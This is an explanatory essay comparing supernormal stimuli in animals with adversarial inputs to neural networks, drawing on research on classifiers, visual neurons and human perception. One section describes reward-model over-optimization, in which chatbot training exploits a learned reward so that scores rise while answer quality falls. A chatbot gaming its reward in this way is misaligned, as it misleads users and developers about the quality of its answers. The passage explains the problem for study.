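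To see why, take an image and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number, *α*. The image eventually enters a last region that extends forever. From then on, the class score with the steepest slope pulls away from the others. The network converts scores into confidences with a formula called softmax, which for two classes is:

confidence in A = exp(*A*) / [exp(*A*) + exp(*B*)]

Suppose that from *α* = 1 onwards, the score for A is *α* and the score for B is 0.8*α* + 0.5. Confidence in A is 43% when *α* is 1, 82% when it is 10 and 99.99% when it is 50. Nothing in the training data supports this confidence, which comes from extending two straight lines, much as a logistic rule extends a bird's preference to eggs it has never seen. The proof holds for almost any starting image, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in the last region.

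A radial basis function (RBF) network behaves differently because its tuned units respond according to distance from stored examples, as the Gaussian egg rule does. Hein and colleagues proved that, far from the training data, such a network spreads its confidence almost evenly over all the classes. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simple RBF network perturbed digits, it got 55% wrong, but its average confidence in the wrong answers was only 1.2%. It also labelled none of their noise images as digits. However, RBF units cope badly with ordinary variation, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deep RBF networks to a low error rate. Similarly, a narrowly tuned bird would not be drawn to giant eggs but might reject some of its own.

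Real images can't become brighter without limit, so the proof does not apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied the pixel values of noise images until a network trained on photographs gave 99.9% confidence, then brought the values back within the valid range. The network still gave more than 95% confidence for nearly all of the images.

Most unfamiliar images have the opposite effect. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets of images and text, with changes such as added noise or sketches in place of photographs. The further the inputs were from the training data, the closer the networks' answers came to the best guess they could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess usually spreads probability over many classes.

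They traced this to unfamiliar inputs matching the network's weights less well, which produced weaker signals inside the network and left its built-in constants to determine the answer. Adversarial inputs were an exception. In both classifiers and gulls, most alterations weaken the response, and finding the ones that strengthen it takes a search or some luck.

### Training a network to be less certain

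Hein and colleagues also tried to correct the problem by training networks to be uncertain about noise. One version added noise images to the training set and penalized confident answers to them. A stronger version first used gradient ascent to find the most confident response near each noise image, then penalized that response. The table gives average confidence for networks trained on ten kinds of object. The lowest possible value is 10%.

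| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the same ten kinds | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 80% | 33% | 26% |
| Photographs of other objects | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Noise | 83% | 10% | 10% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 99% | 11% |
| Perturbed photographs | 100% | 100% | 63% |

Training the network on plain noise corrected its response to plain noise, but a search near those noise images still found others that it classified with almost complete confidence. Training on worst-case noise worked much better, and also reduced confidence in perturbed photographs, which the network had not trained on. It did not reduce confidence in photographs of other objects, which resemble the training images more than noise does.

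Even the stronger method reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. For the same ten kinds of object, multiplying a noise image by about 8 gave an ordinary network 99.9% confidence, while a network given the stronger training required a factor of about 45. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change in the network's architecture could solve the problem.

Smoother units do not seem to stop a network's output from diverging. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exactness at Inference* that the proof covers only ReLUs, and that many networks now use smooth alternatives such as GELUs. When they measured a network of GELUs, its output diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU levels off on one side.

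Another approach measures how familiar an input is. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond, uses a network to convert each input into a point, then uses a density function to estimate how much evidence supports a prediction there. It repeats a proof from an earlier model, NatPN, that under mild conditions this evidence falls towards zero as almost any input moves outwards. The straight-line growth that makes an ordinary classifier more confident moves the point away from the high-density region. But this guarantee applies to inputs far from the training data, and a perturbed photograph may stay close to it.

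### Images that drive neurons above natural levels

Gradient ascent can also produce images meant to excite neurons in a living brain, if a network first learns to imitate those neurons. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* describes the usual procedure. Researchers record an animal's neurons while it looks at natural images, and train a network to predict the recordings. They then use the network to construct an image that should excite a chosen neuron, and show that image to the animal.

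Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo did this in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019) for sites in area V4, a middle stage of the monkey visual system. Their images raised activity at chosen sites above its naturally occurring level. They recorded the sites' responses to these images, so the result does not depend on the network's predictions being accurate.

The comparison with natural images could be stronger, because the natural image that excites a neuron most may not have been among those tested. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* reports that the data came from three macaques and 640 naturalistic images, each a computer-drawn object on a photographic background. Researchers can now search far more images, at least in models. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes screening more than a million naturalistic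 images on models of macaque neurons, alongside images made by gradient ascent.

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, searched for images that strongly activate a monkey's neurons, without using a model of the neuron. They used a genetic algorithm because nobody can calculate the gradient of a living cell. A network generated a set of images, the monkey looked at them, and the images that made the neuron fire most became the parents of the next set. The evolved images activated neurons more than large numbers of natural images did. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, later tested the same search on units in artificial networks, which allow far more trials than a live animal.

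Ponce and colleagues also found that the more an image resembled the evolved one, the more strongly the neuron tended to respond. This suggests that natural images only partly match what the neuron responds to most, as the hidden-preference account would predict. Margaret Livingstone, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress in *These trippy images were designed by AI to super-stimulate monkey neurons* (2019) that the team had evolved a "super-stimulus".

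The term fits the neuron's firing rate, but it is unclear which natural object the image would exaggerate. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. An image that excites such a neuron even more can't exaggerate all three. A similar problem arises with gull chicks, since nobody is sure whether the striped rod exaggerates a bill or a worm. A neuron's firing is also several steps away from behaviour, and neither result shows that a monkey would choose the constructed image over a natural one.

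In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) studied a model that predicts the signals a brain scanner would record while someone watches a video. They used gradient ascent to search for still images that would raise the predicted signal in the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. After 3,000 steps from each of five random starting points, all the images contained something like eyes, a nose or a mouth.

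The best image raised the predicted signal to 0.339, about four times the 0.080 predicted for a photograph of a face. Nobody tested this prediction by showing the image to a person in a scanner. The ratio also depends on the baseline, and falls to about 3.6 if both signals are measured from the model's response to random noise, which was slightly below zero. Bladon and Bent used only one photograph of a face, so another might have scored much higher.

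### Animal patterns shaped against a network

Ornaments might evolve as a kind of adversarial input if natural selection can search a receiver's responses the way gradient ascent searches a classifier's. Laan and de Polavieja (2018) simulated this in *Sensory cheating* for animals that judge a rival's size before deciding whether to fight. A weak animal would benefit from a pattern that made it look larger.

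They made 40,000 images by placing model birds 20 to 40 pixels tall on patches of natural scenery, and trained a network on 35,000 of them to estimate each bird's height. They then held the network fixed and changed the birds' patterns by gradient ascent, averaging the gradients over many backgrounds, angles and light levels. The birds developed stronger edges, darker centres and colours that had not appeared in the training images. The network's height estimates increased for all of them.

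Laan and de Polavieja found that patterns evolved against one network usually worked on four others that had the same training data but different starting weights. They also found patterns that made a bird look larger at every viewing distance. A real signaller would need a pattern with both properties, since it meets many receivers and can't control how far away they stand.

The signal nevertheless remained honest about relative size. Small, medium and large birds all appeared larger than they were, but their order did not change, so a receiver comparing two birds would still pick the larger one. Laan and de Polavieja suggest that larger birds can exaggerate more because they have more pixels to alter.

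They attribute the unusual colours to the birds evolving beyond the training range, where nothing had corrected the network's responses. Peak shift could also explain the colours. The network had to separate birds from natural scenery, which may have acted as an S− and rarely contains pure, bright colours. Training a second network on birds in brightly coloured surroundings would help to decide between these explanations. If the scenery acted as an S−, birds evolved with the second network should be duller.

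The simulation is less like evolution than its evolutionary terms imply. Gradient ascent calculates the best change to every pixel at once, whereas natural selection can only act on the variants that mutations happen to produce. Bright patterns also had no drawbacks for the simulated birds, such as attracting predators. The network never adapted, although Laan and de Polavieja accept that receivers may evolve too, especially in sexual selection. The result shows that exaggerated patterns can exploit a network trained to judge size, but not that guppies, which Laan and de Polavieja suggest as a possible example, evolved their colours this way.

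### Over-optimizing a learned reward

Chatbot training may be another parallel. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The reward model has learned from a limited range of answers, and the adjustment is in effect a search for answers that raise its score. In over-optimization, the score keeps rising after the answers have stopped improving.

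Suppose the quality of an answer depends only on its length, and people have rated answers of 100, 200 and 300 words. The reward model fits a straight line to their ratings.

| Length in words | Actual quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 7.3 |
| 200 | 12 | 11.3 |
| 300 | 15 | 15.3 |
| 400 | 16 | 19.3 |
| 600 | 12 | 27.3 |
| 800 | 0 | 35.3 |

Within the training range, the reward model is never wrong by more than 0.7. A chatbot adjusted to raise the score will write longer answers, and people will like them better up to 400 words. Beyond 400 words, the score keeps rising while the quality falls, and the highest-scoring answer in the table is the worst one. The oystercatcher that chose an egg too large to cover made a similar mistake. A real reward model responds to many features at once, so it may be much harder to tell which one the search has exploited.

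Bladon and Bent's experiment has the same structure but uses a model of the brain instead of a model of people's preferences. They report that maximizing the prediction for one region alone tends to raise the predictions for many others, so they subtracted the average prediction for the rest of the brain. When they allowed colour, the search added a fine texture that raised the predicted face signal slightly, to 0.343. They regard the texture as an adversarial addition that a real face area might not respond to.

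Bashivan and colleagues could check their images by showing them to the monkeys. A developer can similarly ask people to rate the answers that the reward model scores highest. Adding those ratings to the training data extends the range of answers the reward model covers, but the next round of optimization can then find answers outside the new range.

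## Where the parallel with adversarial inputs breaks down

The plovers' white egg looked different from a real one, but the change to the panda image that a network labelled a gibbon was too small to see. The cases also differ in how much changes at once, whether the object switches category, and whether anyone searched for the receiver's mistakes.

### Testing the differences

The white egg exaggerates a contrast that distinguishes eggs from sand, whereas a small perturbation means nothing to people, even after an experimenter magnifies it enough to see. But some supernormal stimuli don't exaggerate a natural feature either. White stripes on a bill are one example, since no gull has them. Animals also respond to things that people miss. Noble and Lehrman's laughing gulls told plaster eggs from real ones, and the experimenters couldn't say how. A perturbation may likewise consist of features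 that distinguish the category but that only a network detects.

An adversarial change can be much smaller than the exaggeration in a supernormal stimulus. The Groningen group's best dummy egg was one and a half times the normal size, while an attack on a photograph can succeed without changing any pixel by more than 2 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. The number of values changed is a less solid difference. Enlarging an egg changes one measurement, while an attack changes many thousands of pixel values, raising some and lowering others, but a larger egg also changes the activity of thousands of the animal's receptors.

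A gull that prefers a giant egg still treats it as an egg, whereas the classifier gave the altered panda the wrong label. Much of this difference arises because a classifier's confidences must add up to 100%, so raising one lowers the others. A gull can find a large dummy both more attractive and more frightening. An attacker can also raise the score for the correct label, so that a picture of a cat scores higher as a cat. This is much closer to how the plovers responded to the white egg.

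The most important difference is that the animal experiments lacked the kind of search used to find adversarial inputs, which limits what they can show. Koehler and Zagarus didn't try thousands of speckle patterns and keep the ones that plovers liked. The Groningen group and Jansson and Enquist came closer, but they varied only a few features. Random changes rarely expose a network's weakness, so even if random specks on eggs didn't change how gulls responded, the gulls could still have the same weakness.

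### Real features, artefacts or crowding

Whether a perturbation is meaningless depends on why it works. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks rely on features that are useful but fragile, meaning that a tiny change to the image can reverse them.

Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by two unrelated measurements. Ear shape differs by 10 units between the average cat and the average dog, with a standard deviation of 5. A fine texture in the fur differs by 0.2 units, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The classifier is right 84% of the time with either measurement alone and 92% of the time with both. An attacker who can change each measurement by 0.2 units hardly affects the ears but can give the average cat the fur texture of the average dog. This attack lowers the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 49% if it uses both measurements, but only from 84% to 83% if it uses ear shape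 alone.

Ilyas and colleagues found the same trade-off in real networks. According to Buckner, removing the fragile features from the training images made networks harder to fool but less accurate. Networks trained only on adversarial images also did well on ordinary photographs, even though the training labels looked wrong to people. For example, a network trained on pictures of dogs that had been altered to score as cats and labelled "cat" could then recognise real cats. The alterations must have contained something that real cats have. If so, a perturbation exaggerates a real feature, and it differs from the white egg mainly in that people can't see which feature is exaggerated.

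Buckner accepts that these features help with prediction but points out that artefacts can help too. You can tell roughly where the sun is from a lens flare, even though the camera produces it. Some of the networks' features may likewise result from how networks process images. The nearest animal counterpart is the cricket circuit that favours songs with less sound because its neurons respond less to long-lasting tones.

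He connects the problem to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald found so far is green, but it also fits the invented word "grue", which means green before a certain date and blue after it. The evidence supports both descriptions equally, so something else must make us expect future emeralds to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped us to notice the similarities that had helped our ancestors. A classifier has no evolutionary history, and its training images may support generalizations that would never occur to a person. Gulls share part of our evolutionary history, which may be one reason why their preference for large, boldly speckled eggs seems less strange to us than a classifier labelling a panda as a gibbon.

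Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that adversarial examples arise at least partly from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by having features share units. These features interfere with one another, but the interference does little harm as long as only a few are present at once.

For example, suppose a network's "frog" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 60 other features, and the network ignores any "frog" total below 0.2. An ordinary photograph that fully activates one of the 60 adds 0.1 to "frog", which has no effect. An attacker who raises all 60 by 0.05 adds 60 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.3, and the network responds as if it had detected a frog.

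Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Networks that packed in more features were generally easier to fool, and training on adversarial inputs made networks pack in fewer. They also studied ResNet18, a standard image classifier, using a second network to estimate which features were active. In the last stage they examined, an ordinary image activated about 126 features and a strongly adversarial one about 351. They couldn't directly change how tightly ResNet18 packed its features, so they can't say how much of its weakness this crowding explains.

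If crowding is the main cause, an image can score as a frog without containing anything froglike, which would make it very different from a striped rod. But brains also have a limited number of neurons, so they could have the same weakness even if no known supernormal stimulus exploits it.

The three theories imply different effects on people. If adversarial inputs exploit real but fragile features, they might influence human vision slightly, in the same direction as they influence networks. If they exploit artefacts of a particular type of network, they should not influence human vision. If they result from crowding, people could be vulnerable to perturbations of their own, but there would be no reason to expect perturbations made for networks to work on them.

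### People and images made for machines

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns. The viewers had to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog. The researchers had altered some pictures to fool a set of ten networks, to which they had added a layer that blurred the input much as the eye does. The alterations changed pixels by up to 32 levels, enough for people to notice.

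Any visible alteration might cause mistakes by spoiling the picture, so the researchers also tested the same alterations upside down. The upside-down versions hardly affected two further networks. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 22 were less accurate with the upright alterations than with the upside-down ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report on what appear to be the same viewers and put the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

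Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered to score as a dog. More than half the time, people chose the answer that the alteration favoured. A loss of picture quality can't explain this preference. With unlimited time, however, people generally still recognised the original object.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people images that had fooled networks and asked them to guess the network's label. In five of their eight experiments, the images were patterns that a search had produced from scratch, rather than altered pictures. Given the network's label and a random alternative, people chose the network's label 74% of the time. With 48 labels to choose from, 88% of people did better than chance.

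Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) pointed out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that this last figure is easy to misread. Someone guessing at random among 48 labels should match the network about once in 48 images, so two matches were enough to count as better than chance. By the same method, about 45% of people who couldn't see the images would have counted as agreeing with the network. Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement instead.

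| Images | Choices | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, with a random alternative | 2 | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns, with the network's second choice | 2 | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns, with every label | 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| Altered three-dimensional objects | 2 | 60% | 50% |

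People did better than chance in every task, but with 48 labels they disagreed with the network on nine images out of ten.

Dujmović and colleagues then asked people to choose between labels for similar-looking objects. The network had labelled one image, a glowing orange curve, as a volcano. People had little reason to choose "volcano" when the other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which can also have a glowing orange curve. Across ten images, people's agreement with the network fell from 50% with random alternatives to 28.5% with similar ones, compared with 25% expected by chance. People seem to have used a colour or curve to rule out unlikely labels, whereas the network chose from 1,000 labels with more than 99% confidence.

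The choice of image mattered just as much. One pattern that the network labelled a chain-link fence looks like a chain-link fence, and one labelled a baseball has crossed red lines like a ball's stitching. But when Dujmović and colleagues used a standard method to make new images of coloured static, people did no better than chance on any of them. There is therefore no general answer to whether people can decipher adversarial images.

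Guessing a label is also different from being fooled. According to Buckner, Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks judge resemblance much as people do but can't distinguish what something looks like from what it is. A person can say that a pattern looks like a baseball without believing it is one. A gull that sits on a wooden egg may lack that distinction, or may make it and find the egg attractive anyway, and we can't tell which from its behaviour.

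Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 levels. In one experiment, 389 people saw two altered copies of the same picture. For example, one copy of a picture of an omelette might be altered to score as a cat and the other as a truck. In some blocks people had to say which copy looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Their answers depended on the question, so they were not simply choosing the more distorted copy.

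With changes of at most 2 levels, people chose the expected picture 52% of the time, a real but tiny effect. A network that was not used to make the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time. In a simple model of noisy choice, 52% means that one picture looks more catlike by 0.07 standard deviations, and 85.3% means a difference of about 1.5. Some of the gap may come from people not paying attention. People typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, according to Google DeepMind's summary of the work, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024).

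Another experiment compared alterations from two types of network, and people found those from one type more convincing. These alterations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people tended to choose the picture whose alteration had stronger edges, which gives a clue to what they were responding to. This looks a little like exaggeration of a familiar feature. It also suggests that the alterations are not entirely artefacts of one kind of network, though most of what affects the networks evidently has no effect on people.

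### Altered images in the monkey brain

These experiments used images made to fool networks, so they may underestimate how easily images designed to fool a brain could do so. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, made images to fool both networks and brains. They recorded from face-selective areas in two monkeys, fitted a network to 22 of one monkey's neurons, and used it to make human faces look like monkey faces. They also made monkey faces look human and turned patches of noise into human faces. For comparison, they blended each image with a real example of the target.

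They estimated how large a change was needed to switch the category half the time. The table converts their results to a typical change per pixel, in levels out of 255. The figures for monkeys and people come from the most effective method, and those for networks come from images made to fool them.

| Change | Monkey neurons | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 32 | 27 | 1.4 |
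| Monkey face to human face | Unclear | 23 | 2.1 |
| Noise to human face | 22 | 8 | 73 |

For the two changes between real faces, people needed alterations 11 to 19 times larger than networks did. Yuan and colleagues describe the gap as more than a hundredfold because they compare the squares of these sizes. They accept that the gap is probably exaggerated, because a network is far easier to search than a brain. Images made to fool networks had almost no effect on the monkeys' neurons and generally didn't work on people.

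The last row reverses the pattern. People saw faces in noise after a small change, whereas the search for an image that would fool the networks needed a larger change than replacing the noise with an actual face. The comparison is not quite fair, because the networks had to prefer "human face" to about 1,000 other labels, while the people were told to look for faces. The images that worked best on people were also blends containing a faint real face. Still, people's readiness to see a face resembles a male stickleback's readiness to court a crude model with a swollen belly, because a few important features are enough in both cases.

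Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, searched more thoroughly for small image changes that strongly affect a brain. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, each picking up the activity of several neurons. Every day they fitted a network to the recordings, used it to find changes that should strongly affect each site, showed the altered images to the monkey, and added the new recordings to the data. Between the second day and the sixth, the smallest changes they tested became 2.7 times as effective. Random noise of the same size had much less effect.

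The sites were surprisingly sensitive. For each one, Guo and colleagues took images from a category that it responded to weakly, such as dogs. A change of about 1.6 levels, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, was enough to make the response as strong as for the site's preferred categories. At about 6.6 levels, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the preferred categories. The altered images didn't usually look like anything from those categories.

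Units in an ordinary network were still about ten times more sensitive than these brain sites, but units in networks trained to resist attacks were slightly less sensitive. A better search for attacks could only increase the sensitivity measured in the brain. A strong response from a brain site therefore doesn't guarantee that the image contains a natural object, or even an exaggerated one.

This doesn't mean that the monkey saw anything unusual. Each change targeted one site, and if 100 sites contribute equally to a decision, doubling the response of one raises the total by only 1%. Guo and colleagues suggest that the brain may correct such errors by combining many neurons, or that behaviour is less reliable than it seems and nobody has searched properly for its failures.

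### Which adversarial inputs the animal cases resemble

The classic supernormal stimuli most resemble patterns like the "baseball", which came from a search that didn't have to stay close to a photograph. Like the striped rod, the baseball pattern has a few visible features that draw a response without the rest of the object. Coloured static is a poorer match because people can't find any such feature in it, and the altered panda is poorer still. The closest biological parallel to the panda is Guo and colleagues' images, but those changed the activity of neurons, while the classic animal cases concern behaviour.

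Biologists could find out whether behaviour has the same weakness by using the Guo group's method on an animal's choices. Chickens would be suitable, since Jansson and Enquist's birds already chose between signals by pecking a screen. The experiment could run as follows:

1. Train hens to peck photographs of eggs and ignore photographs of pebbles.
2. Show them many pairs of egg images, and fit a network that gives each image a value *v*, so that the probability of choosing A over B is 1 / (1 + exp[*v*(B) − *v*(A)]). An image whose value is 1 higher should win 73% of the time.
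3. Use gradient ascent to make two sets of images with higher values. In one set, any change is allowed. In the other, no pixel may change by more than 8 levels.
4. Let the hens choose between the new images and the originals, add their choices to the data, refit the network and search again.
5. After several rounds, test the best images on new hens with the same training.

The repeated fitting is essential. Yuan and colleagues found that models fitted only to unaltered images poorly predicted neurons' responses to altered ones, so the first round would probably produce images that the model wrongly predicted the hens would prefer.

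The final test should compare the unrestricted images with the most attractive of several hundred real eggs, and with eggs that have only been enlarged or given more contrast. If the search also produces large eggs with bold speckles, ethologists had already found by hand much of what there was to find. If it produces something that hens prefer even though it looks nothing like an egg, the parallel with adversarial inputs is much closer than the classic cases suggest.

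The slightly altered images need a different control: images with the same alterations turned upside down. If hens prefer the images with upright alterations, their behaviour has the same weakness as the networks in the panda example. A preference as weak as the 52% found in people would take about 4,900 choices to detect reliably, or 245 from each of 20 hens, and more if the hens differ from one another. A 60% preference would take about 200 choices in total.

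The same design could help distinguish between explanations of supernormal stimuli. One group of hens could learn to reject pebbles paler than the eggs, and another to reject darker ones. If peak shift is the explanation, the search should produce darker eggs for the first group and paler eggs for the second. If groups with identical training ended up with quite different favourites, and each preferred its own, that would be good evidence of hidden preferences.

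Rewarding hens with food for particular choices during the tests would teach them new preferences, so the researchers should give food at random. They would also have to calibrate the images to the hens' receptors, because screens mix colours for human eyes and chickens see ultraviolet light.

Even then, the experiment would explore a learned preference. To explore an inborn one, such as gull chicks' attraction to stripes, researchers would have to combine a few choices from each of several hundred newly hatched chicks, because a chick that has seen many test images is no longer naive.
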